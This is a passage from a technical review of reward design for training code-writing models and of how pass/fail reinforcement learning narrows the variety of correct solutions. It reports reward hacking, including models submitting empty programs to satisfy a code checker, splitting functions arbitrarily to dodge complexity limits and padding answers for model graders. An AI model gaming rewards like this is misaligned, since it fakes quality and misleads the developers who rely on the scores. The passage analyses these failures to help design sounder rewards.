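A model rewarded only by a checker can score well by writing no code. In early experiments without a reward for passing tests, Yao and colleagues' model learned to submit empty programs or bare comments. On the contest problems, 99.8% of the programs from the smallest model trained this way had no warnings, but it passed the tests on only 4.4% of the problems, down from 19.7% before training. Adding the checker's score to the test score reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. With equal weights, a blank program that runs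 earns 0.5 for having no warnings, the same as a working program with one missing annotation.

Human checks are rarer. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) trained a model on a combined score from several Python analysers and reports that expert annotators found the code improved. But Kadam describes a user study of a different system in which reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied an analyser.

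Kadam also trained two Gemma 4 models on a combined reward, which removed about 14 analyser warnings per thousand lines of code. The most relevant comparison is best-of-n sampling, in which an untrained model writes several programs and a ranking formula picks one. Training clearly beat this method only on the analysers' own warning counts. The two were about equal on most independent measures, such as complexity and a judge model's ratings. Training is still useful because the trained model needs one call instead of four. The larger model lost about 8 to 11 points of correctness on one benchmark after each of three kinds of fine-tuning, but that benchmark had probably leaked into the training data, and the model's scores rose on newer problems.

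A complexity limit is just as easy to evade. An agent could cut the function with a complexity of 12 in the erosion example in half at an arbitrary line and call the halves `process_part_1` and `process_part_2`, with complexities of 7 and 6. Erosion would fall from 0.42 to zero, but the code would be harder to read. Orlanski and colleagues use erosion only for evaluation, and agents that never see the score have no incentive to split functions this way.

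### Rubrics graded by a model

Some aspects of code quality are hard to express as linter rules but easy to describe in a sentence, such as whether a function sits in a sensible place or follows the pattern of the functions around it. A rubric lists such criteria, and a language model decides which of them an attempt satisfies. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), another model writes a rubric for each issue. The rubric can list the files and functions that the agent should change, describe the kind of edit, and require the agent to stay within a step budget and avoid repeating useless checks. Each criterion has a weight, as in FrontierCode.

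A rubric this specific can reject good work. If it requires a change in the parser, an agent that fixes the same bug in the file loader loses credit. When the rubric comes from the maintainers' patch, the reward also resembles a similarity score and favours one solution for each issue. One maintainer had a sound reason for the `LOG_WARNING` criterion, but a model trained on many criteria from the same reviewers would learn their general preferences as well as their reasons.

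The grader's preferences also affect which code is rewarded. Kadam cites a study in which a model's readability scores for Python had almost no correlation (0.02) with human ratings. Other work cited in the same review found that judge models favour longer answers.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models on legal and financial questions, using other models as graders. Whichever grader supplied the reward, the average answer grew from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, just short of the 5,000-token limit. The training had no effective KL penalty to restrain this growth. A coding agent trained with a similar reward might add documentation, comments and tests that nobody needs, since each addition is another chance to satisfy a criterion.

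FrontierCode's makers try to find such weaknesses in advance. Each task's writer plays a lazy or hostile programmer and looks for a bad solution that scores well, then writes a good but unusual solution to check that it isn't marked down. The writer also produces four solutions of different quality, to confirm that their rubric scores spread across the range from 0 to 100%. Lu and colleagues use these checks for an evaluation, but a reward needs them more, because the search for gaps during training lasts far longer than any task writer's.

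### Pairwise comparison

Judges often find it easier to say which of two programs is better than to score either one. A training setup can therefore compare each passing attempt with every other and set its reward to the share of comparisons it wins. With four passing attempts and consistent judgements, the rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

The drawback is that one program always wins. If the four programs differ only in their variable names, their rewards are still spread from 0 to 1, and training favours whichever names the judge ranks highest. Over thousands of groups, a slight, meaningless preference could become the agent's usual style. Allowing ties helps, as does asking for each comparison in both orders and counting only consistent answers.

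The published systems use preference pairs for somewhat different purposes. Masud and colleagues report that the developers of aiXcoder-7B-v2, a code-completion model, built pairs from reference code, which teaches the model to prefer code like the reference. Repairity uses a learned preference to rank candidate repairs. Neither example gives a figure for how pairwise rewards affect maintainability, so the case for them rests mainly on the reasoning above.

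### Quality only among passing attempts

Whatever the measure, a designer can apply it only to attempts that pass the tests. With $S$ equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and $Q$ a quality score between 0 and 1, the reward is

$$R = S(1 + bQ),$$

where $b$ is the size of the bonus. A blank program now earns 0 however clean it is. With a bonus of 0.1, the long version of `read_config` might earn 1.02 and the short one 1.09. FrontierCode's blockers follow the same principle, as does Posterior-GRPO.

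The closest figures on code quality come from systems that revise programs after a model has written them, without training the model. Of the two that Kadam compares, one accepted revisions only if they also did well on a fitness measure, and its share of correct programs rose from 38.2% to 47.8% as it fixed problems flagged by code analysers. The other, AutoSafeCoder, reduced security warnings but lowered correctness from 90.9% to 87.8%. The two used different models and tasks, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

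Giving a quality bonus only to programs that pass the tests keeps quality from replacing correctness, but even a small bonus can still have a large effect on training. Suppose four of eight attempts pass, and two of those four earn the full bonus of 0.1. Under GRPO, the passing attempts get an advantage of +1.09 with the bonus and +0.90 without it, while the failures get −1.00, so correctness matters most. If all eight pass and four earn the bonus, the advantages are +1.00 and −1.00. A correct program that misses the bonus because of a few superfluous comments is then discouraged as strongly as a failure was in the mixed group. The remedy is again to leave out the division by the standard deviation, although even a small, steady push can eventually produce a strong preference.

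The tests also have to be sound. A catch-all error handler that passes a weak test suite may be shorter and tidier than the proper fix, and the bonus would then favour the wrong patch. The method works as intended on easy tasks with good tests, where most attempts pass, but it does very little on hard tasks, because few attempts pass and only those that do are scored for quality.

Just as held-out tests check correctness, code quality needs to be checked with a measure that isn't in the reward, preferably one of a different kind. If training uses Pylint, a common Python linter, the separate measure could be the amount of duplicated code or a maintainer's judgment of a few dozen patches.

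## Why a pass or fail reward narrows the range of solutions

Several mathematical analyses conclude that training with a plain pass or fail reward concentrates the policy's correct outputs on fewer solution modes, even though every passing program gets the same score. A solution mode is a group of correct outputs that count as the same solution by some stated measure. Papers call this narrowing "diversity collapse" or "mode collapse". A quality bonus, by contrast, deliberately steers the policy toward one kind of passing program.

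*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes narrowing from ordinary learning, in which training improves the policy by moving probability from failing programs to passing ones. Narrowing happens among the passing programs, when a few modes displace others that the initial policy used fairly often. The displaced modes rarely disappear, because a language model gives almost every output some probability, but they can become too rare to matter.

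### Every correct mix earns the same reward

A policy that repeats one correct solution scores as well as one that varies, as Lochab and colleagues showed, because for a single task the average reward is just the total probability of the correct outputs,

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}^+}\pi(y),$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^+$ is the set of outputs that the verifier accepts. $J$ cannot exceed 1, and any policy that writes only correct outputs reaches 1.

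Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the objective as completely flat across policies that produce only correct outputs. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) states as a proposition that the optimum puts all probability on one correct output, but its own proof shows that any distribution over correct outputs does equally well. Maximising the reward therefore doesn't require narrowing to a single solution. The explanation for the narrowing has to come from the path that training takes.

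### One training step

The proofs use a softmax policy, which gives each output a number called a logit. An output's probability is $e$ raised to its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all outputs. One step of gradient ascent on $J$, with step size 1, changes the logit of output $y$ by

$$p_y\,(r_y-J),$$

where $p_y$ is its current probability and $r_y$ its reward. Suppose the policy fixes the configuration reader's crash on an empty file with an explicit check 40% of the time and with a rewritten loop that needs no check 20% of the time. The other 40% of its patches still crash, so $J$ is 0.6.

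| Output | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit check (correct) | 0.400 | 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = +0.16 | 0.469 |
| Rewritten loop (correct) | 0.200 | 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = +0.08 | 0.217 |
| Still crashes | 0.400 | 0.4 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.24 | 0.314 |

Both correct solutions gain, but the ratio between them rises from 2 to 2.17.

The policy writes the check twice as often as the loop, so the step raises the check's logit by twice as much. Raising the logits multiplies the probabilities, by about 1.17 for the check and 1.08 for the loop before rescaling. The ratio between them therefore rises above 2, and the next step starts from a wider gap. If the step instead added 0.08 to the check's probability and 0.04 to the loop's, the ratio would stay at 2. Lochab and colleagues give the general rule that the expected change in the logarithm of the ratio is proportional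 to $A^+(p_1-p_2)$, where $A^+$ is the advantage of a passing attempt and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two probabilities.

Real training estimates this step from a handful of attempts, so chance also affects the result. Even if the policy is equally likely to write either of two solutions, one will usually appear more often in a group of eight attempts and be reinforced more. Lochab and colleagues tested this on a small softmax policy with three correct outputs. The policy concentrated on the output that started out most likely, and under GRPO it settled on an arbitrary one when all three started out equally likely. They compare the process to Pólya's urn, in which someone draws coloured balls and adds more of whatever colours come up. The expected share of each colour in that urn never changes, so the comparison captures the role of chance but not the steady drift in the table.

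Solutions that lose probability can also disappear from the samples. Lochab and colleagues describe the loss as irreversible once a solution's probability is far below 1/K, where K is the number of attempts in a group. There is no sharp threshold. With eight attempts, a solution with a probability of 1/8 appears in 66% of groups, one at 1% in about 8%, and one at 0.1% in fewer than 1%. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected size of the update to a solution's logit also shrinks toward zero with its probability. Recovery is therefore very slow, though not strictly impossible.

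### How far the concentration goes

The advantage $A^+$ shrinks toward zero as the policy improves, and the push shrinks with it. The table continues the worked example with exact steps of the same size.

| Success rate | Steps taken | Ratio of check to loop | Loop's share of correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 2.0 | 33% |
| 90% | about 7 | 3.2 | 24% |
| 99% | about 60 | 8.1 | 11% |
| 99.9% | about 540 | 23 | 4% |

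The loop's probability rises for three steps, to 0.228, then declines for the rest of training. As d'Aliberti and colleagues state, the limit is winner-take-all, with both the success rate and the leading solution's share of successes approaching 100%. But the ratio eventually grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of steps. In this example, stopping at 90% success would produce a moderate shift, while training for hundreds more steps to gain the last few points would remove most of the variety.

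When attempts are sampled in groups, the training signal becomes intermittent as well as weak. At a 99% success rate, all eight attempts pass in 92% of groups of eight, and those groups give no signal. *What Broke & Why* describes the tasks that still produce both passes and failures within a group as a band that shrinks from both ends as training proceeds.

The choice of algorithm affects how quickly the range of solutions narrows more than which solutions remain. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that, for a single task, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL (which divides each advantage by the group's average reward) follow the same average path at different rates. The same reasoning applies to GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation instead. When seven of eight attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of +0.38 with this division and +0.125 without it, so GRPO keeps narrowing the range about three times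 as fast as Dr. GRPO on tasks that the policy has nearly mastered.

Larger groups should not help much either, because the exact steps in the table correspond to an infinitely large group and still narrow the range of solutions. In training runs on tasks with many valid answers, d'Aliberti and colleagues raised the group size from 16 to 24 and found results consistent with this. At the end of training, two correct answers to the same problem differed 0.4% of the time with groups of 16 and 0.8% of the time with groups of 24. But raising the group size by half is a weak test when alternative answers have become so rare.

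### The objective or the update rule

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the training objective itself causes this collapse. Expected return (the average reward) weights each outcome's reward by its probability, so more likely outcomes receive larger updates. They call collapse inevitable under this objective, whatever the exploration strategy or optimisation algorithm. In one test, on a grid with four equally good regions, a policy trained with GRPO put most of its probability on a single region, even with an entropy bonus (an extra reward for randomness).

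d'Aliberti and colleagues build on that analysis and draw a different conclusion. The binary reward doesn't prefer the concentrated policy, they write, and the concentration comes from the optimisation dynamics.

The same objective doesn't force collapse under every update rule. Suppose each step multiplied the probability of every correct output by 1.5 and then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to one. The probabilities in the worked example would go from 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40 to 0.46, 0.23 and 0.31. Expected return would rise from 0.60 to 0.69, and the ratio between the two correct outputs would stay at exactly 2. Repeating the step would bring the success rate arbitrarily close to 100% without any narrowing. Sinha and colleagues' theorem is therefore narrower than their claim, since it assumes a softmax policy and gradient ascent on its logits. A forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may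 be fueled by the update equation*, also attributes collapse to the update rule. It compares ordinary policy gradients, which can raise the logit of a favoured action without limit, with an alternative that does not.

Sinha and colleagues also overstate how fast the ratio grows. They describe the growth as exponential, which would require the push on the leading outcome's logit to stay constant or increase. In the worked example, the push on the check's logit falls from 0.16 in the first step to 0.075 in the seventh.

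The dispute barely changes the prediction for a coding agent trained with GRPO, because language models use a softmax and GRPO follows the gradient. It matters more for choosing a remedy. Sinha and colleagues change the reward, while d'Aliberti and colleagues keep it unchanged and add a second source of updates.

### Whole solutions and shared weights

All these proofs assume that each solution has its own independent logit. A language model instead writes a program token by token, using the same weights for every program, so reinforcing one program also changes the probability of others. Narrowing would be slower than in the table if reinforcing the explicit check also made the rewritten loop more likely, and faster if it made the loop less likely.

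Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, measured how reinforcing one correct solution changes the probability of another. They took correct solutions to mathematics problems by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and had another model sort them by method. For each solution, they computed the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction to move the weights to make that solution more likely. The dot product of two gradients shows how much reinforcing one solution raises or lowers the probability of the other. Solutions that used the same method reinforced each other much more strongly than solutions that used different methods, which had weak or negative effects on one another.

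That makes it reasonable to treat a whole method as one action, as the simpler proofs do. Programs could differ from mathematical arguments, though, because two fixes to the configuration reader may share the search for the right file, the reproduction script and most of the surrounding code. Reinforcing those shared parts would make both fixes more likely.

Shared weights also connect different tasks. In the simple model, narrowing on a task nearly stops once the policy almost always solves it. In a network, training on harder tasks keeps changing the weights, and a habit it reinforces could keep displacing alternatives on the task already solved. The proofs for separate solutions do not cover this case.

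Huang, Xu and Li also prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and the length of attempts, GRPO and two of its variants eventually put nearly all probability on one strategy. They argue that this loss of variety explains why accuracy sometimes falls abruptly late in training, as it did with all five recipes they tried. This explanation is less certain than the proof, because d'Aliberti and colleagues saw narrowing while accuracy held or improved, and late collapses also have other causes, such as the malformed turns that Liu and colleagues at Snowflake identified.

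### What a KL penalty preserves

Lochab and colleagues and d'Aliberti and colleagues leave the KL penalty out of their analysis. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask what policy would maximise the reward with the penalty included. With the usual form of the penalty, the answer is

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

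where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ the penalty coefficient. The ratio between any two outputs is therefore

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\beta}.$$

Two correct outputs have the same reward, so the exponential factor is 1 and their ratio stays the same as in the reference model. If the reference is the starting policy from the worked example, the best policy at β = 0.5 writes the check 61% of the time, the loop 31% and the crashing patch 8%. At β = 0.1, the crashing patch almost disappears, and the check is still twice as likely as the loop, at 67% to 33%.

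GX-Chen and colleagues still count this as collapse, because they want every good solution to be common. If the reference model writes one correct solution fifteen times as often as another, the best policy does too, whatever the value of β. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* compares the trained policy with the initial one, so by its definition nothing has narrowed. The penalty's optimum suits a developer who wants to keep the model's initial variety, but not one who wants to increase it.

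Training may not reach that optimum. In the worked example, when the success rate reaches 90% and the ratio reaches 3.2, a penalty with β = 0.05 lowers the ratio only about a quarter as strongly as the reward raises it. The policy therefore overshoots the optimum, and the penalty restores the original proportions only later, if training lasts long enough.

Dymetman also argues that a weak KL penalty can favour a narrow policy even though the theoretical optimum is not narrow. As the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the ideal policy approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with all incorrect outputs removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. A real network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly, so training can only approximate it. He compares two approximations in an example with three correct outputs. One is correct 93% of the time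 and stays close to the filtered model's proportions. The other is correct 98% of the time but produces the same solution in 88% of cases. When β is below about 0.064, the second scores higher on the penalised objective because its 5-point gain in accuracy outweighs its larger KL penalty. Dymetman supports the argument with toy examples, so how strongly it applies to large models is unknown.

Developers who drop the penalty, as Together AI did, leave the proportions of correct solutions entirely to the dynamics.

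### Small bonuses and large preferences

The same formula applies when a reward distinguishes between passing programs. The best policy multiplies the reference model's preference for one program over another by the exponential of their reward gap divided by β. The table gives this factor.

| β | Reward gap of 0.01 | Reward gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.22 |
| 0.05 | 1.22 | 7.4 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | about 22,000 |
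| 0.001 | about 22,000 | about 3 × 10⁴³ |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that setting, a designer who adds a style bonus of 0.1 only to break ties in effect specifies a policy that always uses that style.

With a quality bonus, the short version of `read_config` earned 1.09 and the long version 1.02. If the reference model writes the long version five times as often as the short one, then at β = 0.05 the gap of 0.07 multiplies the preference for the short version by about 4, and the best policy still writes the long one slightly more often. At β = 0.01, the factor is about 1,100, and the short version becomes about 200 times as common as the long one. The effect of a bonus therefore depends on β as well as on its size. With no penalty, any consistent bonus makes the highest-scoring style the only optimal one, although a training run of ordinary length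 may leave the model far from using it exclusively.

Learned scores and penalties for effort rank passing programs, so correct solutions no longer all receive the same reward. When every attempt passes, GRPO enlarges these differences by dividing by the standard deviation. The added terms do not bring back variety, because training still favours one solution, which the terms now determine instead of chance.

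Even a strict pass or fail reward can contain hidden gaps of this kind. Suppose the reference model picks the explicit check and the rewritten loop equally often, and patches with the check pass 90% of the time while those with the loop pass 80%. If the policy can learn which individual patches pass, it keeps the passing patches of both kinds, and at a small β the best ratio is only 9 to 8. But if failures are unpredictable, as when a test times out at random, the model can only choose between the two approaches. Their average rewards differ by 0.1, so at β = 0.05 the best policy prefers the check by 7.4 to 1. Huang, Xu and Li similarly assume a fixed average reward for each strategy when they prove that no fixed penalty can prevent concentration if the gap is large enough relative to β.

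Some of this narrowing is desirable, since users benefit from the more reliable approach. But the conventional approach may also pass more often only because the maintainers wrote their tests for it, and training would shift the policy towards it just as quickly.

### When the best solution becomes rarer

Partial credit also creates reward gaps between complete and nearly complete fixes, and the danger is that the policy stops producing the complete ones. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this coverage collapse in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. Coverage means how readily the policy produces any optimal output, regardless of how similar the optimal outputs are, so it differs from variety among correct solutions.

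Suppose a policy has a 20% chance of writing a complete fix, a 70% chance of writing a patch that passes 95% of the tests, and a 10% chance of writing a worthless patch. The rewards are 1, 0.95 and 0, so the average reward is 0.865. One exact gradient step of size 1 raises the average to 0.876 but lowers the chance of a complete fix from 20% to 19.8%. The step favours the nearly complete patch, despite its lower reward, because the policy writes it so much more often.

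Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct an extreme case of this. Their base model needs at most six tries, on average, to produce an optimal response. During training, the reward rises at every step, but the probability of an optimal response becomes exponentially small, and the basic policy-gradient method (REINFORCE) needs exponentially many more steps to recover it. The result holds with exact gradients and a separate logit for each response, so neither sampling noise nor shared weights can be the cause.

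With a strict pass or fail reward and exact steps on a single task, the average reward cannot rise while optimal outputs become less likely, because the average reward is the probability of an optimal output. The theorem therefore has little bearing on narrowing among passing programs. It is a reason for caution about partial credit and learned scores, where the average can rise while the model loses the only patches that fully solve the task. The proof relies on a constructed worst case, so it shows that this loss is possible but not how often it occurs in practice.

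A KL penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent coverage collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to improve substantially, and a weak penalty has a strong effect only after the optimal response has become extremely rare. Huang, Jiang and colleagues propose regularly replacing the reference model with the current policy. Each round then needs only a small improvement, so the penalty can be strong. They prove that several algorithms with such resets efficiently find near-optimal policies when the base model has good coverage.

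Under the formula of GX-Chen and colleagues, an algorithm that solved each round exactly with a pass or fail reward would multiply the probability of every correct output by the same factor, as in the example with 1.5. Even with resets, the correct outputs would therefore keep their relative proportions from the base model through any number of rounds. Practical algorithms take a limited number of gradient steps and solve each round only approximately, so some of the drift toward the most common solution could return within each round.

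## Measuring how varied a trained model's programs are

The proofs predict that a policy's most common solution will crowd out the others. They treat each solution as a single choice, but two programs can be alike in some respects and different in others. To test the prediction, researchers have to sample programs before and after training and decide which ones count as different, and their results depend heavily on that decision.

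### What pass@k leaves out

Researchers sometimes treat a fall in pass@k at large k as a sign of lost variety. For a single problem, however, pass@k depends only on the probability $p$ that one attempt succeeds:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose two policies each fix the configuration reader's empty-file crash in 60% of attempts. One always adds an explicit check, while the other uses the check in half of its successful attempts and the rewritten loop in the other half. Both have a pass@4 of 0.974 and identical scores at every other k.

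A model's average pass@k over a benchmark reflects how its successes are spread across problems but doesn't measure how varied its programs are. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@k of 50% for every k. A model that solves each problem half the time has the same pass@1 but a pass@10 of 99.9%. Either model could be writing the same correct program each time it solves a given problem, or dozens of different ones.

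A varied set of attempts can include a success where similar attempts would all fail, so a fall in pass@k may mean that the policy's programs have become less varied. It may also mean that the policy makes more mistakes with the same approach. Pass@k can also rise while the programs become less varied.

An alternative measure, the number of different correct programs, rises with accuracy. Suppose a policy solves a problem in two of eight attempts, each in a different way, so the count is 2. After training, it succeeds in all eight attempts, six in one way and one in each of two others, so the count is 3. The policy appears more varied, although most of its correct programs are now the same.

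### Pairwise correct-mode diversity

d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid this problem with a measure that ignores failed attempts. Pairwise correct-mode diversity is the probability that two randomly chosen correct answers to the same problem belong to different solution modes:

$$1-\sum_c q_c^2,$$

where $q_c$ is the share of correct answers in mode $c$. If three modes have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the chance that two answers match is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, so the diversity is 0.46. An even split among three modes gives 0.67, and a single mode gives 0.

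The effective number of modes is 1 divided by the chance of a match. It is the number of equally common modes that would produce the same diversity. The uneven split has 1.85 effective modes, while the even split has 3.

A researcher has only a sample of answers, so they estimate variety as the share of pairs that differ. Ten correct programs split into groups of 7, 2 and 1 make 45 pairs, of which 23 differ, for an estimate of 0.51. Putting the sample shares into the formula would give 0.46, which is too low because it also compares each program with itself. The estimate is undefined for a problem with fewer than two correct answers.

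### JPlag diversity

Pairwise correct-mode diversity requires a rule for sorting programs into modes. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, do without one and use JPlag, a tool that teachers use to detect plagiarism in programming assignments. JPlag compares the structure of two programs and largely ignores variable names, layout and comments. It gives each pair a similarity $s$ between 0 and 1. JPlag diversity is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of $n$ programs:

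$$1-\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}s(y_i,y_j).$$

If three programs have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.6 and the diversity is 0.4.

One example shows the advantage of JPlag over comparing words. The task was to find the largest value in a list of mixed types. Two programs that differed in little more than their variable names had a JPlag similarity of 1.00 but a word overlap of 0.45. Two others, one using a loop and one using a list comprehension (a compact Python expression for building a list), had a lower JPlag similarity, 0.68, but a higher word overlap, 0.56.

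However, both programs in the second pair go through the list and take the maximum, so JPlag detects differences in expression as well as differences in approach. Le Bronnec and colleagues acknowledge that programs with the same algorithm can have low similarity, and that similar-looking programs can behave differently. Differences in expression still matter when judging whether a model's code becomes formulaic, but they shouldn't be mistaken for differences in approach.

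An average also does not show how the programs are grouped. If every pair in a large set has a similarity of 0.6, the diversity is 0.4. The diversity is also about 0.4 if the set is split evenly between copies of two designs that have a similarity of 0.2 to each other. Pairwise correct-mode diversity, with each design as a mode, would be about 0.5 for the second set.

### Short programs before and after training

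Le Bronnec and colleagues trained three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of Python problems: the short exercises in MBPP and the competition problems in Code-Contest and TACO-Cobalt. The reward depended only on whether a program passed its tests. They then sampled 200 programs for each of 915 test problems and compared each trained model with its starting point on every problem, for a total of 2,745 comparisons.

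| Measure | Rose | Fell | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 45.5% | 13.5% | +9.5 points |
| pass@100 | 24.5% | 5.6% | +10.6 points |
| JPlag diversity | 36.1% | 57.2% | −0.046 |
| Vendi score | 33.3% | 65.3% | −0.53 |

The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different programs from their embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent each program. Both diversity measures fell more often than they rose, while pass@100 improved, so pass@100 alone would not have shown the change in diversity.

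The averages published for the trained models imply that JPlag diversity fell by only about a tenth, from roughly 0.43 to 0.39. The choice of model matters much more. After the same kind of training, Olmo3-7B had a diversity of 0.555 on MBPP and Qwen3-8B only 0.305. When Le Bronnec and colleagues repeated the training of the smallest model five times, the standard deviation of its diversity between runs was 0.024 on MBPP and 0.049 on TACO-Cobalt. The fall is probably real, because averaging over nine combinations of model and dataset should remove much of that noise. More than half of the comparisons come from MBPP, whose programs are only a few lines long.

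A more serious problem is that these figures include failed programs. In all nine trained models, the correct programs were more alike than the full set of samples, so training that only replaces failures with successes can lower the diversity score. If half of a model's programs are correct, pairs of correct programs have an average diversity of 0.3, and all other pairs average 0.5, the overall diversity is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the success rate then rises to 60% and nothing else changes, the overall diversity falls to 0.428. That drop of 0.022 is about half the mean change in the study, even though the correct programs are as varied as before. Le Bronnec and colleagues report correct-only figures for the trained models but not for the models before training, so the size of this effect in their data is unknown.

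Le Bronnec and colleagues kept the version of each model with the best pass@10 on a separate set of problems, which could also hide narrowing. If variety helps pass@10, this choice favours versions from before the narrowing became severe. Overall, the study is fair evidence that training on tests makes a model's samples somewhat more repetitive, and weaker evidence that its correct solutions become less varied.

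### Tasks with many right answers

d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench to separate accuracy from variety. It has five kinds of task, each with many valid answers, and a program that both checks an answer and identifies its mode. In one task, the model colours a graph so that no two connected points share a colour. In another, it picks ingredients for a snack within nutritional limits.

Qwen2.5-3B was trained on each of the five kinds of task with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL. Each of the 15 combinations of task and algorithm was trained five times and tested on 128 new problems. Training lowered average pairwise correct-mode diversity in 14 of the 15. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, that number was as low as 22.

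Diversity fell much more than in the JPlag study. Averaged over the tasks where the measure was defined, the drop was 51% to 65% in Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-1B, and about 99% in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

The measure ignores failures, but accuracy can still affect the comparison by changing which problems have at least two correct answers. If training lets a model solve hard problems that have few easy alternatives, average diversity may fall even though variety on the original problems hasn't changed. To control for this on the graph and snack tasks, d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 64 new answers per problem and used only problems with at least two correct answers both before and after training with Dr. GRPO. Diversity fell in all 30 training runs, across all three models and both tasks. This is the cleanest evidence of narrowing among correct answers, although neither task involves writing code.

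The Python task does, but in an unusual form. The model receives four numbers, such as 18, 82, 91 and 93, and writes a one-line function that returns a divisor of each, other than 1 and the number itself. The mode is the list of divisors returned. These four numbers allow 32 different lists. Consider three correct answers:

```python
lambda n: 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 if n % 3 == 0 else 7
lambda n: 3 if n % 3 == 0 else 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 7
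lambda n: 7 if n == 91 else 2 + n % 2
```

The top two programs differ only in the order of their checks, but they count as separate modes because one returns 2 for 18 and the other returns 3. The bottom program works quite differently from the top one but counts as the same mode because it returns the same four divisors. The fall from 73 to 22 therefore reflects less variety in the values that programs return. A model could lose that variety while keeping several coding styles, or keep it while losing styles. When d'Aliberti and colleagues grouped each divisor with its partner (2 with 9 for the number 18, for example), their results for the Python task changed more than those for any other task.

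Before training, the smallest model's eight answers to a Python problem contained 7.99 different texts on average. In all five runs with Dr. GRPO, it ended up giving the same text eight times. It solved only about a third of the problems on average, so it was often repeating a wrong answer. The model therefore lost variety among its wrong answers as well as its correct ones.

ModeBench's design probably explains part of the difference between its results and the JPlag study's. Its problems are designed to have many answers, its models reply without writing out their reasoning, and its main comparison uses the last version of each model rather than the best one. ModeBench shows that training on a pass or fail reward can remove most of the variety among correct answers. The JPlag study is a better guide to ordinary programming exercises, where the change was modest.

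### Low variety in frontier models

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven commercial and open frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. On average, the models had between 1.17 and 1.47 effective modes. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured every graph correctly in 1,024 attempts at one difficulty level, but 95.1% of pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. If it had used all the valid colourings equally, the figure would have been about 19%. On Python problems at the same level, 512 attempts at each problem produced an average of 1.34 lists of divisors out of about 355 possible ones.

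These results can't be attributed to reinforcement learning, because d'Aliberti and colleagues tested the models only after their developers had finished training them. Pretraining, training on worked examples and training on human preferences could all have contributed. Diversity also changed with settings at the time of use. Switching off explicit reasoning raised it from 0.15 to 0.36 for Grok 4.3 but lowered it from 0.23 to 0.15 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

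The models also had little reason to vary their answers, because each request was a separate conversation that asked for exactly one answer. For the divisor problems, always returning the smallest divisor is a sensible, general method that produces the same list every time, so low variety on this task may partly reflect a good choice of method.

### More distinct programs, more duplicates

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, compared Llama models before and after several kinds of further training. They found that the trained models produced a greater variety of outputs of acceptable quality, which seems to contradict the narrowing account.

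Each of their 108 open-ended prompts described an input, such as a list of tuples of four real numbers, and asked for a function that processes it, without specifying what the function should do. The researchers sampled 32 programs per prompt. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input, and two valid programs counted as the same if they always returned the same outputs. In its simplest form, their measure, effective semantic diversity, is the number of different valid programs divided by the number sampled.

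Suppose a base model writes 8 valid programs out of 32, all different, and a trained model writes 28 valid programs, of which 14 are different. The score rises from 0.25 (8/32) to 0.44 (14/32), even though half of the trained model's valid programs are repeats. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in models trained on preferences. Among valid programs alone, these models generally repeated themselves more than models trained only on worked examples, but they scored higher overall because far more of their programs were valid.

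The two findings are compatible, and which one matters depends on how the model is used. The trained model is the better choice for a developer who wants as many different working programs as possible from 32 samples. The narrowing account concerns variety among the successful programs, and the study supports it only indirectly, because none of the comparisons isolates training on code tests. Validity was also easy to achieve, since a program that returned 0 for every input would have counted as valid.

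### Problems that a model no longer solves

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning makes a model lose solutions it could previously find. For code, they took up to 2,048 samples per problem and recorded which problems each model solved at least once. The table gives their results for version 5 of LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems.

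| Model after reinforcement learning | Solved before | Solved after | Problems lost | Problems gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters | 46.4% | 43.0% | 21 | 10 |
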